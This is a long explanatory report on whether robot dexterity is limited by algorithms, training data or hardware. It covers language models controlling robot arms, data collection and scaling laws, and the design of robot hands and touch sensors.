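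Yet the company itself attributes the results to earlier training data. When it gave the same task data to a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robots, the model completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through on average. Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as a data problem: machines are bad at physical skills because the web contains so little about them. People don't write instructions for moving an arm around a greasy pan, partly because everyone can already do it and partly because nobody knows how to put it into words.

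Data also seem to limit how far the skills transfer. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. If that held for the sock task, which took about eight hours of data, one step further would take 80 hours and two steps 800. The claim that algorithms are the limit can be read as saying that a better algorithm would need only two or three times as much data for each step, rather than ten. Aschenbrenner's view depends on researchers finding such an algorithm.

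In January 2026, Holson published a harder set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them. Several, such as catching a thrown egg and hammering in a nail, require speed or strength. A robot can spread peanut butter at a tenth of human speed, but it can't catch an egg that slowly. Faster policies would help, and faster arms might too, so it's hard to say how many of these tasks are limited by algorithms.

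### The argument from human learning

A person who has never turned a sock inside out can learn it from one demonstration, while Physical Intelligence's robot needed 176. The human brain seems to show that a far more efficient way of learning exists. If so, researchers could look for it without collecting more data or building a better hand. Aschenbrenner makes this argument about AI in general. He thinks current models are many orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, which leaves much room for better algorithms.

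But a fair comparison should also count the person's earlier practice. A child awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 13,000 hours by age three. Physical Intelligence's model was trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Holson's impression is that robots now have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer." If he is right, the robot has needed perhaps a few times as much physical experience as the child to reach that dexterity, a much smaller gap than 176 to one.

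This comparison is very rough. The robot's model had also learned from the web, and the child spent much of those 13,000 hours doing things other than handling objects. Both facts make the child look more efficient, as does a three-year-old's ability to pick up a toy in a strange house without retraining. Still, the comparison suggests that much of what looks like a better learning method is earlier experience. The model without earlier robot training, which is the closest equivalent to an adult without a childhood, failed every task.

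People also learn slowly when their earlier experience helps little. Physical Intelligence gives the example of learning the violin, where an expert's instructions are only a starting point and the student still has to practise. Adults learn the sock task quickly because they already know how to pinch, pull and push cloth.

Evolution could also be part of the explanation. If Erdil is right that it mostly supplied a good way of learning, this strengthens the case for algorithms, because a method that fits in the genome can be described in less than a gigabyte. But a method that small could still be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and it developed the brain and the body together, so a method that works well with a human hand might not work as well with two rigid fingers.

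Touch is the most important difference between human and robot bodies. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told The Economist that robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones, which can easily find a single grain of sand. When a cup slips, a robot with only cameras may not detect the slip until the cup is falling, so it learns less from the mistake than a child would. An hour of practice may therefore give a person more information than it gives a robot. If so, people learn faster partly because of their hands, and a better algorithm wouldn't close the whole gap.

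A 20-year-old has been awake for a little over 100,000 hours, so a learner with human senses and a human brain needs no more experience than that to become as dexterous as an adult. A thousand robots working around the clock would log the same number of hours in about five days. If researchers found an algorithm as good as the brain's, collecting enough data would be fairly easy, provided the algorithm worked with a robot's poorer senses, which nobody has yet shown.

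### Language models at the controls

Before GPT-6 Astra showed that it could steer a robot arm directly, language models mostly helped robots with planning. In 2022, for example, Google's SayCan system used one to work out that a robot cleaning up a spill should first fetch a rag. Understanding Robots reports that Astra was briefly the highest-rated system on a robot-control benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

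Astra's best-known feat is painting with a robotic arm, and The Economist wrote that it "can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge." For the demonstration, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model an arm, some brushes and a picture to copy, and the result was very good after five iterations. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that the arm cost about $150, and that Astra planned where to begin and watched its progress through a camera. The result is impressive, but painting tolerates small errors, since a brush that lands a few millimetres off still leaves a recognisable bridge.

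Astra was less successful at tasks that required precision or rapid control. 虎嗅网 reports that it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Conventional software helped by calculating the joint angles needed to move the gripper to the position Astra specified. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

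*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a study for the AI data company Toloka, found that Astra's success at controlling a two-armed robot depended heavily on how the model was connected to it. When Astra used camera images to choose the movements itself, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the test. Each attempt with direct control cost about $5, and the researchers had to adjust for the model's slow responses.

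These results support Aschenbrenner in one important respect. Users got useful control out of Astra without upgrading the arm or collecting demonstrations for it, so general progress in AI can carry over to robots. An AI system good enough to automate research might then be a fairly good robot controller from the start. The results are weaker evidence that robots lacked better algorithms in particular, because OpenAI also used vast amounts of computing power and data to train Astra. The training data aren't public and may include recordings of robots.

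The result closest to human learning came from Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, whose team filmed a person doing a new task, gave the video to Astra, and asked it to do the same with a robot arm. According to 虎嗅网, Astra succeeded on the first try. If robots could do this regularly, they wouldn't need most of the hours of demonstrations that fine-tuning now requires. So far there is only one reported success, with no count of failures.

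Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on the robot itself, so a robot would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed.

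Algorithm research has often solved problems of speed and size. Aschenbrenner points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, was about ten times as fast, with similar scores on reasoning tests. The same speedup would cut a two-second pause to a fifth of a second, close to the response time of Physical Intelligence's model. It would help less with tasks that depend on gentle contact. In a separate simulated test that Laurente-Ticong describes, seven of nine language models broke a dish at least once, despite being told in their instructions that it was fragile.

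## The case that data are the limit

Robots have far less training data than language models do. The best-known estimate of the difference comes from Ken Goldberg's 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data at the time amounted to about one year. At that rate of collection, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to produce a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT.

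He suspects that robots need even more data than language models, because physical work is more complex. Teleoperation is also a slow way to collect data. In the interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025), he points out that eight hours of tedious work at the controls produce only eight hours of data.

### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the figure and doesn't set out the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct for text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and that a person reads 238 words a minute:

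15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years

This reader never sleeps. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 270,000 years.

The result also depends on which language model robots are meant to match. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3's data would equal about 1,800 years of robot data. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, but its success in 2020 persuaded many researchers that training on more data would keep working. If robots follow a similar path, they could start to improve quickly long before anyone has collected 100,000 years of data.

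### How much data robots have now

Data collections have grown enormously since Goldberg's editorial, mostly because companies now record people instead of robots. Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese electronics company, uses handheld grippers that people can take into homes, shops and factories. The startup Generalist AI has people wear pincers on their hands while they work (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). Nvidia films tasks from the worker's point of view and tracks the worker's head and hands (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). DYNA Robotics also uses first-person video, according to gmagazine.

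Datasets from real robots are smaller. The figures below for the largest open dataset, Physical Intelligence and a Beijing training centre come from Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*, It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* and Zhang's (2026) *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. The last column assumes 24 hours of recording a day, to be comparable with the reader who never sleeps.

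| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset | Robots doing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Xiaomi, robots in homes | Robots doing household tasks | 7,200 | 0.8 |
| Physical Intelligence, first model | Robots doing tasks | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Beijing humanoid training centre | Robots doing tasks | nearly 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Xiaomi, without robots | People using handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
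| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting packages for customers | about 193,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI | People wearing pincers | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia's Human-1M | First-person video with hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| DYNA Robotics | First-person video | over 1,000,000 | 114 |

Nvidia has released a tenth of its robot data. Even the largest collections of robot data are almost 900 times smaller than Goldberg's 100,000 years, but only about 16 times smaller than GPT-3's 1,800 years.

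The gap would also take much less than 100,000 years to close if companies used more robots, as It Can Think points out in reply to Goldberg. If 100,000 robots recorded day and night, they would need one year and would record about 877 million hours. At $20 an hour, an invented figure that leaves out the price of the robots, this would cost about $17.5 billion. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid startups in the first 11 months of 2026, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The gap is large, but an industry with a few times as much money could close it within years, provided the data were good enough.

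Reading time is a doubtful unit for this comparison because it depends on how fast people read. If people read twice as fast, the gap would halve without anyone recording more robot data. Nobody knows, either, how many hours of folding laundry are worth an hour of reading. A person reads about 19,000 tokens in an hour, while Physical Intelligence's robot arms receive 180,000 commands, each covering every joint. But most of those commands barely differ from the one before, so they contain much less information than 180,000 unrelated commands would.

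A human lifetime might be a better comparison. Xiaomi has roughly 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, about as long as a 20-year-old has been awake, and Generalist has about five times as much. Yet no robot is as dexterous as a 20-year-old. Either robots trained with current methods learn less from each hour than people do, or the recordings leave out something important.

### What the recordings leave out

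Teleoperation records camera images and the position of every joint on the same kind of robot that will later do the task, so the policy learns only movements that the robot can make. Instrumental's *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet* adds that these recordings include force signals, but many robots lack the sensors to record them. The operator often can't feel the object either. Potter notes that this makes it hard to collect good examples of delicate handling, and understands that only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful for training.

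A person using a handheld gripper can feel some of the resistance of a stiff lid and adjust. The recording shows the adjustment, but not the force that prompted it unless the gripper has force sensors. It also contains no joint angles for the robot's arm, which may not reach around a cupboard door as easily as a person can.

Ordinary video leaves out more. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of the data gap he estimates, and much of it shows people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. But software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image, and he doesn't expect it to in the foreseeable future. Tracking the hands during filming, as Nvidia does, solves much of this problem. O'Shei points out that human video still lacks joint torques, touch and the limits of any particular robot's motors. For example, a video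 of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the hand squeezes.

Researchers can record touch from people. In a kitchen at MIT, the roboticist Daniela Rus and her team use sensors to record volunteers' fingertip pressure, as well as their movement and gaze, while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Collecting a million hours of this data is harder than collecting a million hours of video from wearable cameras.

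Simulation can give a number for every force, but those numbers are only as accurate as its model of contact. Robots at work record real contact and failures, but only on jobs they can already do. Goldberg says that industry saves little of this data, partly because most industrial robots repeat the same movements, such as welding the same joint.

The largest collections therefore have the least information about force and touch. This may matter less than it seems, since Physical Intelligence's robots could judge some forces from camera images of bending rubber. But another million hours of video may add little for tasks where the fingers hide the contact.

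### What a power law says about cost

If more data would fix robots, their performance should improve as the data grow. Researchers often describe such improvement with a power law:

Y = βX<sup>α</sup>

Here Y is how far the robot falls short of a perfect score, X is the amount of data, and β is a constant that sets the starting level. The exponent α is negative, so Y shrinks as X grows. The closer α is to zero, the more data each improvement takes.

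Suppose a robot trains on 10 objects and fails with 40% of new ones (the numbers are invented). The table shows how many training objects it would need to fail less often.

| Failure rate with new objects | Objects needed if α = −0.5 | Objects needed if α = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | about 100 |
| 10% | 160 | about 1,000 |
| 5% | 640 | about 10,000 |
| 1% | 16,000 | about 2.2 million |

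With an exponent of −0.5, each halving of the failure rate takes four times as much data. With −0.3, it takes ten times as much. That is close to Holson's impression of how much more data each step towards generality needs, if a step means halving the failures. A company might be able to collect enough data for a robot that works nine times in ten but not for one that works 99 times in 100, even though both need the same kind of data.

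In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the number of objects, environments and demonstrations in the training data, then scored the policies on new objects and in new environments. The shortfall from a perfect score approximately followed a power law in both the number of training objects and the number of training environments. But they found no clear power law when they added demonstrations with the same objects in the same environments. This suggests that someone with time for 1,000 demonstrations should record 10 cups in each of 10 kitchens, ten times each, rather than one cup 1,000 times.

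Each of their curves rests on only six data points. The researchers knew that some errors might remain however much data they added, but six points were too few to estimate how many. If a robot can't feel objects slipping, for example, its failure rate might level off at 5% however many objects it practises with. Only a better method or better hardware would then reduce it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

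Companies have since tested much larger datasets, though they have published fewer details. DYNA trained models on collections ranging from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours of human video. It says that performance followed a scaling law that carried over to robot data the model hadn't seen. Nvidia claims to have found the "first-ever dexterity scaling law," based on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. Xiaomi reports that its model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the data and the model grew.

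A model can have low prediction error and still fail at a task. It might predict nearly every movement in a recording of someone unscrewing a lid, but get the last quarter-turn wrong and drop the jar. Xiaomi's result shows that the model is learning from the extra data, but not how much more often it would complete a task.

According to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Generalist reports that its April 2026 model, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time on several simple tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Generalist presents both models as evidence for scaling, and by April it had more than 500,000 hours of data.

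Data alone probably don't explain the improvement. With an exponent of −0.5, the drop in failures from 36% to 1% would require about 1,300 times as much data, so the earlier model would have had to learn from only about 400 hours. That is implausibly little for a model that Generalist built to show the benefits of scale. Either the exponent is much steeper for these simple tasks, or the company also improved its methods or used more computing power.

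Its next model, GEN-1.5, is more interesting because it could often do tasks that Generalist hadn't deliberately put in the training data. Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Brief training on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The robot also learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and when researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it used that instead.

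Generalist says it neither redesigned the model nor trained it specifically to learn from single demonstrations. If so, the model's ability to learn this way came from broad training on physical data, and some problems that seem to need better algorithms actually need more varied experience. The company compares a short demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already. But the tasks last only seconds, and Generalist describes the model's absolute performance as modest, according to Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026).

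The data apparently have to be physical. Andrew Barry of Generalist said on a podcast from the trade association A3 (2026) that Wikipedia is "not all that helpful" for dexterous robots compared with data on dexterous tasks. His view fits the tests by Figure and Physical Intelligence, in which robots did far worse without earlier training on physical data.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that test their own models and need investors to pay for more data. Together with the work of Lin and colleagues, this evidence makes a good case that more varied data still improve robots. It doesn't yet show how much data a reliable household robot would need, because the companies' reports rarely give an exponent for how success at real tasks improves with data.

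### The robot that needed training for every medicine

A scaling law also holds only for a particular learning method. A better method can lower β, so that the robot fails less often with the same data. If α is −0.3, a method that halves the failure rate has the same effect as collecting ten times as much data. So when a robot fails with new objects, it is hard to tell whether it needs more data or a better method.

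Galbot's G1 robot began work in a Beijing drugstore in March 2026, where it finds medicines on the shelves, packs them and puts them in a pickup cabinet (CGTN, 2026). It moves slowly, though Galbot told Understanding AI that robots in newer deployments are twice as fast as the one in the warehouse the newsletter visited. The more serious problem at that warehouse was that Galbot had to train the robot for every new item.

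MedService reports that each of Galbot's pharmacy warehouses stocks 5,000 to 6,000 items. A person who has picked up a few dozen medicine boxes can pick up the next one without training. A robot that has practised with thousands of boxes and still needs training for the next one seems to have learned about each box separately and little about boxes in general, which at first looks like a failure of the learning method.

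But the robot may handle most new boxes reasonably well before it has trained on them. A 90% success rate would be too low for a pharmacy, even if it would be impressive in a laboratory, so Galbot might train the robot on each item just to gain the last few percentage points. MedService gives its accuracy as more than 95%, with a worker stepping in after three failed attempts. The robot must also find the right medicine among thousands of similar packages, so some of the training may teach it to recognise the item rather than grasp it.

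Robots Asia, a product catalogue, claims that the G1 can handle bags, bottles and boxes without anyone setting up a separate routine for each product. This fits what Understanding AI saw if the robot has a general way of grasping but must still learn what each new package looks like.

Other machines seem to need less preparation. ABB's Robotic Item Picker uses suction, and ABB says that its vision software adapts to changes in an item's size without prior knowledge. If so, retraining for every package can be avoided. But suction also avoids some of the difficulty of placing fingers around a box, so the software may not be the only reason for the difference.

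An experiment in Nvidia's *GR00T N1.5* comes closer to separating data from method. Nvidia tested two versions of its humanoid model on objects that had not been in their training data. The older version never succeeded, and the newer one succeeded 15% of the time. After further training on videos of people that included the objects, the newer version succeeded 55% of the time. But the videos helped only because researchers had found a way for a robot to learn from recordings of people.

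The startup Rhoda AI makes a similar claim on a larger scale. Koetsier reports in *Rhoda AI* that the company cut the robot data it needs from more than 10,000 hours to between 8 and 10 by learning from internet video. This is the company's claim about its own product. Even if it is right, Rhoda still depends on a huge amount of data, in the form of video.

Poor transfer is therefore best described as a shortage of data that current methods can use. More recordings would help, and so would methods that learn more from existing recordings. The Galbot case is weak evidence for either explanation, because nobody has published how well the robot handles new items before it trains on them, or whether it needs less training per item as it gains experience.

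### "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?"

In May 2025, six roboticists debated this question at the closing session of a large robotics conference in Atlanta, with Goldberg as moderator. Science Robotics published a version of the debate in August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025).

Daniela Rus and her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake argued for relying on data. Rus said that equations describe controlled surroundings well but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry in enough detail to program a robot to do it. Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. Engineers used to program a robot's recovery from mistakes by hand, but as his team collected demonstrations across more tasks, the robot began to recover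 without such programming.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," which is especially dangerous where a failure could hurt someone. Billard said robotics differs from vision and language because real data are scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Park argued that engineers should build in what they already know about motion and force, so that the robot doesn't have to learn it from examples.

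Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with models. He described robots that learned only from raw data and struggled with rare cases that a physics-based model could have predicted.

The two sides disagreed less than the title suggests. Billard's point that data are scarce supports the view that data are the limit today, even though she argued against relying on them. Tedrake accepted that robots will probably need both data and models, and that adapting language models isn't enough without sensors for force and touch. He also said solving robotics may take decades. They disagreed mainly over how much structure engineers should supply in advance, which is largely a question about algorithms.

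It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, by a roboticist who used to favour the more traditional approach, concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually." It credits two inventions with starting the current boom, a cheap teleoperation kit called ALOHA and a handheld gripper called UMI. A single research arm used to cost about $30,000, and a mobile ALOHA kit with four arms now costs only a little more. On this account, robots lacked data partly because data-collection hardware was expensive. The article also predicts that human demonstrations will eventually run out and that robots will then have to collect their own data.

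### Goldberg's case for conventional engineering

Goldberg also thinks that learning from data will eventually succeed, but he doubts that investors and the public will wait. Deepak Pathak, who runs SkildAI, calls getting the data a "chicken-and-egg problem." Robots at work could collect huge amounts of data, but they need data before they are good enough to work.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots started. Conventional software relies on geometry and physics, and divides a job into parts that engineers can test and repair separately. In a package-sorting robot, for example, a trained network might choose where to grip a parcel while conventional software calculates the joint angles and plans a path that avoids collisions. The combination can be reliable enough to sell before the network alone would be. The robot records data on every parcel it handles, and the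 company uses the data to improve the robot and teach it related skills.

His main examples are Waymo's robotaxis and the package-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's robots drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when this happens. In four years the robots sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data. The company has used these data to develop robots that stack packages, a task Goldberg considers very different from sorting.

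The example shows that robots' work can fund data collection, but the scale is still far too small. Collecting 22 years of data in four years is equivalent to running five or six robots without a break. Collecting 100,000 years of data in a decade would take 10,000 robots running without a break. Most of them would also have to do work other than sorting packages, since Lin and colleagues found that new objects and environments help much more than repetition.

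Andrei Danescu, a co-founder of the British company Dexory, values repetition over variety. He told Lichtenberg that the useful data are repetitive and boring, recorded in the same way every day. Dexory sells such data, and its robots scan warehouse shelves without handling the goods. Repetitive data are useful for learning how a warehouse changes over time, but they would help a robot less in picking up an unfamiliar object.

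Goldberg's plan also needs enough jobs for robots to start with. Understanding AI points out that conventional automation already does most of the individual tasks that are worth so much effort. The best starting points are jobs like parcel sorting, where the objects vary too much for older robots but the surroundings and the task stay nearly the same. A home robot has no such starting point, because a kitchen changes from day to day and few families would pay for a machine that can do only one chore.

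## The case that hardware is the limit: hands and touch

Most recordings of physical work leave out what the hand feels, and most robots can't feel it anyway. In September 2025 Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that this will keep humanoids clumsy however much companies spend on training them. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, and one of his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he isn't a neutral critic.

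### Brooks's argument

Brooks begins with machines' success at transcribing speech, labelling images and writing text. Humanoid companies hope that a large network and enough data will work for hands too. Brooks objects that none of the three systems learned from raw signals. In speech recognition, software cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a design that imitates the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models read text that another program has divided into tokens, and writing is an old technology for recording language.

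Touch has no equivalent of the telephone. No device can record how a match feels between two fingers and replay the feeling to someone else, so engineers don't know which parts of the touch signal a robot needs.

Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long. The gripping side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Different kinds respond to pressure, stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

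Robots have nothing comparable to the human sense of touch. In 2025, Figure and Tesla both planned to train their humanoids on video of people working. Brooks concludes that the robots won't learn dexterity this way, because video doesn't record what the people's hands felt. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Brooks's history is accurate, but three cases don't establish a rule, and one of them partly contradicts it. He says himself that everyone had expected language models to need some experience of the real world, and that they did well without it. The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and had just lost the feeling in them, whereas a robot would learn without touch from the start. She also still lit the match, and though it took her four times as long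 as usual, she compared well with most of the robots in Epoch AI's assessment.

In the comments, a reader brought up Kim Stenger, a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and falls well short of what factory work requires. His example of a task that needs touch is picking the right object out of a bag without looking. He told another reader that he has nothing against other kinds of sensor and predicts failure only for ordinary cameras used alone, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests.

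### The hardware claim and the data claim

Brooks makes two independent claims, which call for different remedies. His hardware claim is that nobody has built a hand with anything like human touch, or jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. His data claim is that video of hands is the wrong thing to learn from, because it omits the forces. Even with perfect artificial skin, a company would have few recordings of touch to train on. Volunteers in sensor gloves could record a million hours, but a robot couldn't feel the contacts in those recordings if its fingers lacked touch sensors.

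The shortage of touch data has started to ease. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) lists a model trained on about 3,000 hours of data from 21 kinds of touch sensor. It also lists handheld grippers with touch-sensitive fingertips that have collected more than 10,000 hours. These amounts are small next to a million hours of video, but companies can pay for more. In one study it describes, a policy that learned from people's recorded touch succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 29% for the best alternative. The policy was still improving at 1,000 demonstrations per task.

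Brooks also questions the algorithms. Current policies turn what the robot senses now into what it does now, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If so, a robot might need a different way of learning as well as better fingers.

### Human hands and robot hands

The human figures below come from Brooks, from Second Thoughts and from *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* in Communications of the ACM. The robot figures for fine detail and small forces also come from the ACM article. Most of the other robot figures are makers' claims that Pei collected. The strength figure for the ILDA hand, a research design, comes from *SyLink Hand* (2026). One newton (N) is roughly the weight of 100 grams.

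| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Separate joint movements | About two dozen | 20 to 22 in leading models |
| Strength | About 69 N in a pinch between two fingertips | 15 N (Wuji), 20 N (Sharpa) or 34 N (ILDA) at a fingertip |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 1,500 sensing points (Xiaomi) |
| Finest detail at a fingertip | About 3 mm | 0.03 to 0.1 mm with the best sensors |
| Smallest force difference | About 0.16 N when pressing with 1 N | Errors of about 0.03 N with the best sensors |
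| Working life | Decades, and it heals | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, by makers' ratings |

Robot hands no longer lack joints. Most commercial hands had about six independently moving joints, and only a few had more than 12, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (December 2025). But the Chinese company Unitree now offers a human-sized hand with 22 such joints for about $6,500, while the older Shadow hand, long a standard in research, costs more than $100,000. More joints would probably add little. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 joints grasped more reliably than simpler ones, but the benefit diminished beyond 23.

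Finger speed isn't the obstacle either. The fingers of Awiwi, a German research hand with springs in its drive, reached about 3,500 degrees per second, fast enough to bend a joint 90 degrees in about a fortieth of a second. Size is still a problem for some designs. According to *DexLink Hand* (2026), the commercial DexHand 021 is almost 30 centimetres long, far longer than a human hand.

Published strength figures for robot hands may be unreliable. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) compared 33 hands and found that only six had specifications from peer-reviewed papers with a stated test. "Fingertip force" referred to six different measurements, including how hard a finger resists someone pulling on it. Researchers have also done little to check the newest hands. None of the 113 papers Abuelsamen reviewed on training robot hands used one from Tesla, Figure or seven other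 companies that have announced hands. The most popular was the Allegro, which has four fingers and no touch sensors.

### Why the combination is hard

According to Second Thoughts, some robot hands match the human hand on individual attributes, but none comes close on all of them together. The main reason is that strength, precision, durability and touch compete for the same small space.

Designers can move a robot hand's fingers by putting a small motor beside every joint. This makes the fingers precise and easy to simulate, but motors that fit are only 6 to 8 millimetres wide, so they are weak and overheat easily. Designers can also put large motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords, as human tendons do. This makes the hand light and strong, but the cords stretch, rub and go slack, so the robot's estimate of its finger positions becomes inaccurate. The Faive Hand, a research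 design with cords, failed to turn a cube for this reason, according to its designers. A third option is to drive the fingers with rigid rods. These are strong, durable and cheap (one such hand costs about $930), but they link joints together, so the fingers can't move as independently.

Adding touch makes the problem harder. Sensors have to sit at or just under the surface, where the hand rubs against everything it handles. Many work only if the skin is soft enough to deform, and soft materials wear out quickly. The sensors' wires also have to pass through joints that bend thousands of times a day.

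The designers of ORCA, a cheap research hand, tested its durability. Pei reports that the hand ran for 10,000 cycles without failing. But according to Abuelsamen, the silicone skin deteriorated on two fingertips after 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires snapped on three after 4,500 to 7,000. A new fingertip could detect 0.05 N, about the weight of a sheet of paper, while a worn one needed 6.38 N, about the weight of a full half-litre bottle. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so it would wear out such skin within about half a day.

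The rest of the hand lasts longer, but at 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, a hand rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would still reach its limit in only one to two months. Pei warns against reading this as a replacement schedule, because makers don't test under the same loads or agree on what counts as failure. Heavy objects can shorten a hand's life drastically. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. The startup Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. At one bend per grasp and 10,000 grasps a day, wires that met this target would last more than five years.

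Pei concludes that robot hands are now limited by their durability under realistic loads, not by their number of joints. Durability matters for learning as well as for customers. Physical Intelligence's robot practised folding T-shirts 1,200 times. If each attempt took five grasps, the total would be 6,000 grasps, more than ORCA's fingertip skin could survive. A laboratory that wants a robot to learn by touch might have to replace the robot's fingertips several times before it learned one task, and the touch readings would drift as each set wore down.

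Companies could make fingertips cheap and easy to replace instead of making them last. DIGIT, a touch sensor for robot fingers, costs about $15 to make in batches of a thousand, and DH-Robotics sells a hand whose sensors can be removed without taking the finger apart. That would be good enough if fingertips lasted a month, but replacing them twice a day on a home robot would be a nuisance however cheap they were.

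### How tactile sensors work

The most detailed touch sensors have a soft gel pad at the fingertip and a tiny camera behind it. When the finger presses on a key, the key dents the gel and the camera photographs the dent. Markers on the gel shift sideways if the key pulls on it, which shows that the key is starting to slip. But the camera takes up room, so these sensors make fingers bulky and often cover only the inner side of the tip.

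Magnetic sensors have small magnets or magnetic particles in a soft skin, above chips that measure magnetic fields. Pressing or dragging the skin moves the magnets, and the change in the field shows the strength and direction of the force. PaXini, a Chinese company, puts 1,140 magnetic sensing cells on one hand.

Resistive skin contains a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. A grid of electrodes measures the resistance at each crossing to produce a pressure map. This is the cheapest and simplest method, and most manufacturers choose it for mass production. Capacitive skin has two conducting layers with a soft layer between them. Pressure pushes the conducting layers closer together, which changes how much charge they store.

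These touch sensors produce such different data that recordings from one are hard to use on a robot with another. Speech researchers could reuse recordings more easily because different microphones produce similar ones.

### Policies with and without touch

The cleanest comparison comes from the Toyota Research Institute, in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted a two-fingered gripper with two cheap resistive pads, each with 512 sensing points. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with the same learning method, and changed only what the robot could sense. Every policy had cameras that viewed the workspace, and some also had a wrist camera. The table shows success rates on the three tasks tested both with and without the wrist camera. Each rate is based on 60 attempts.

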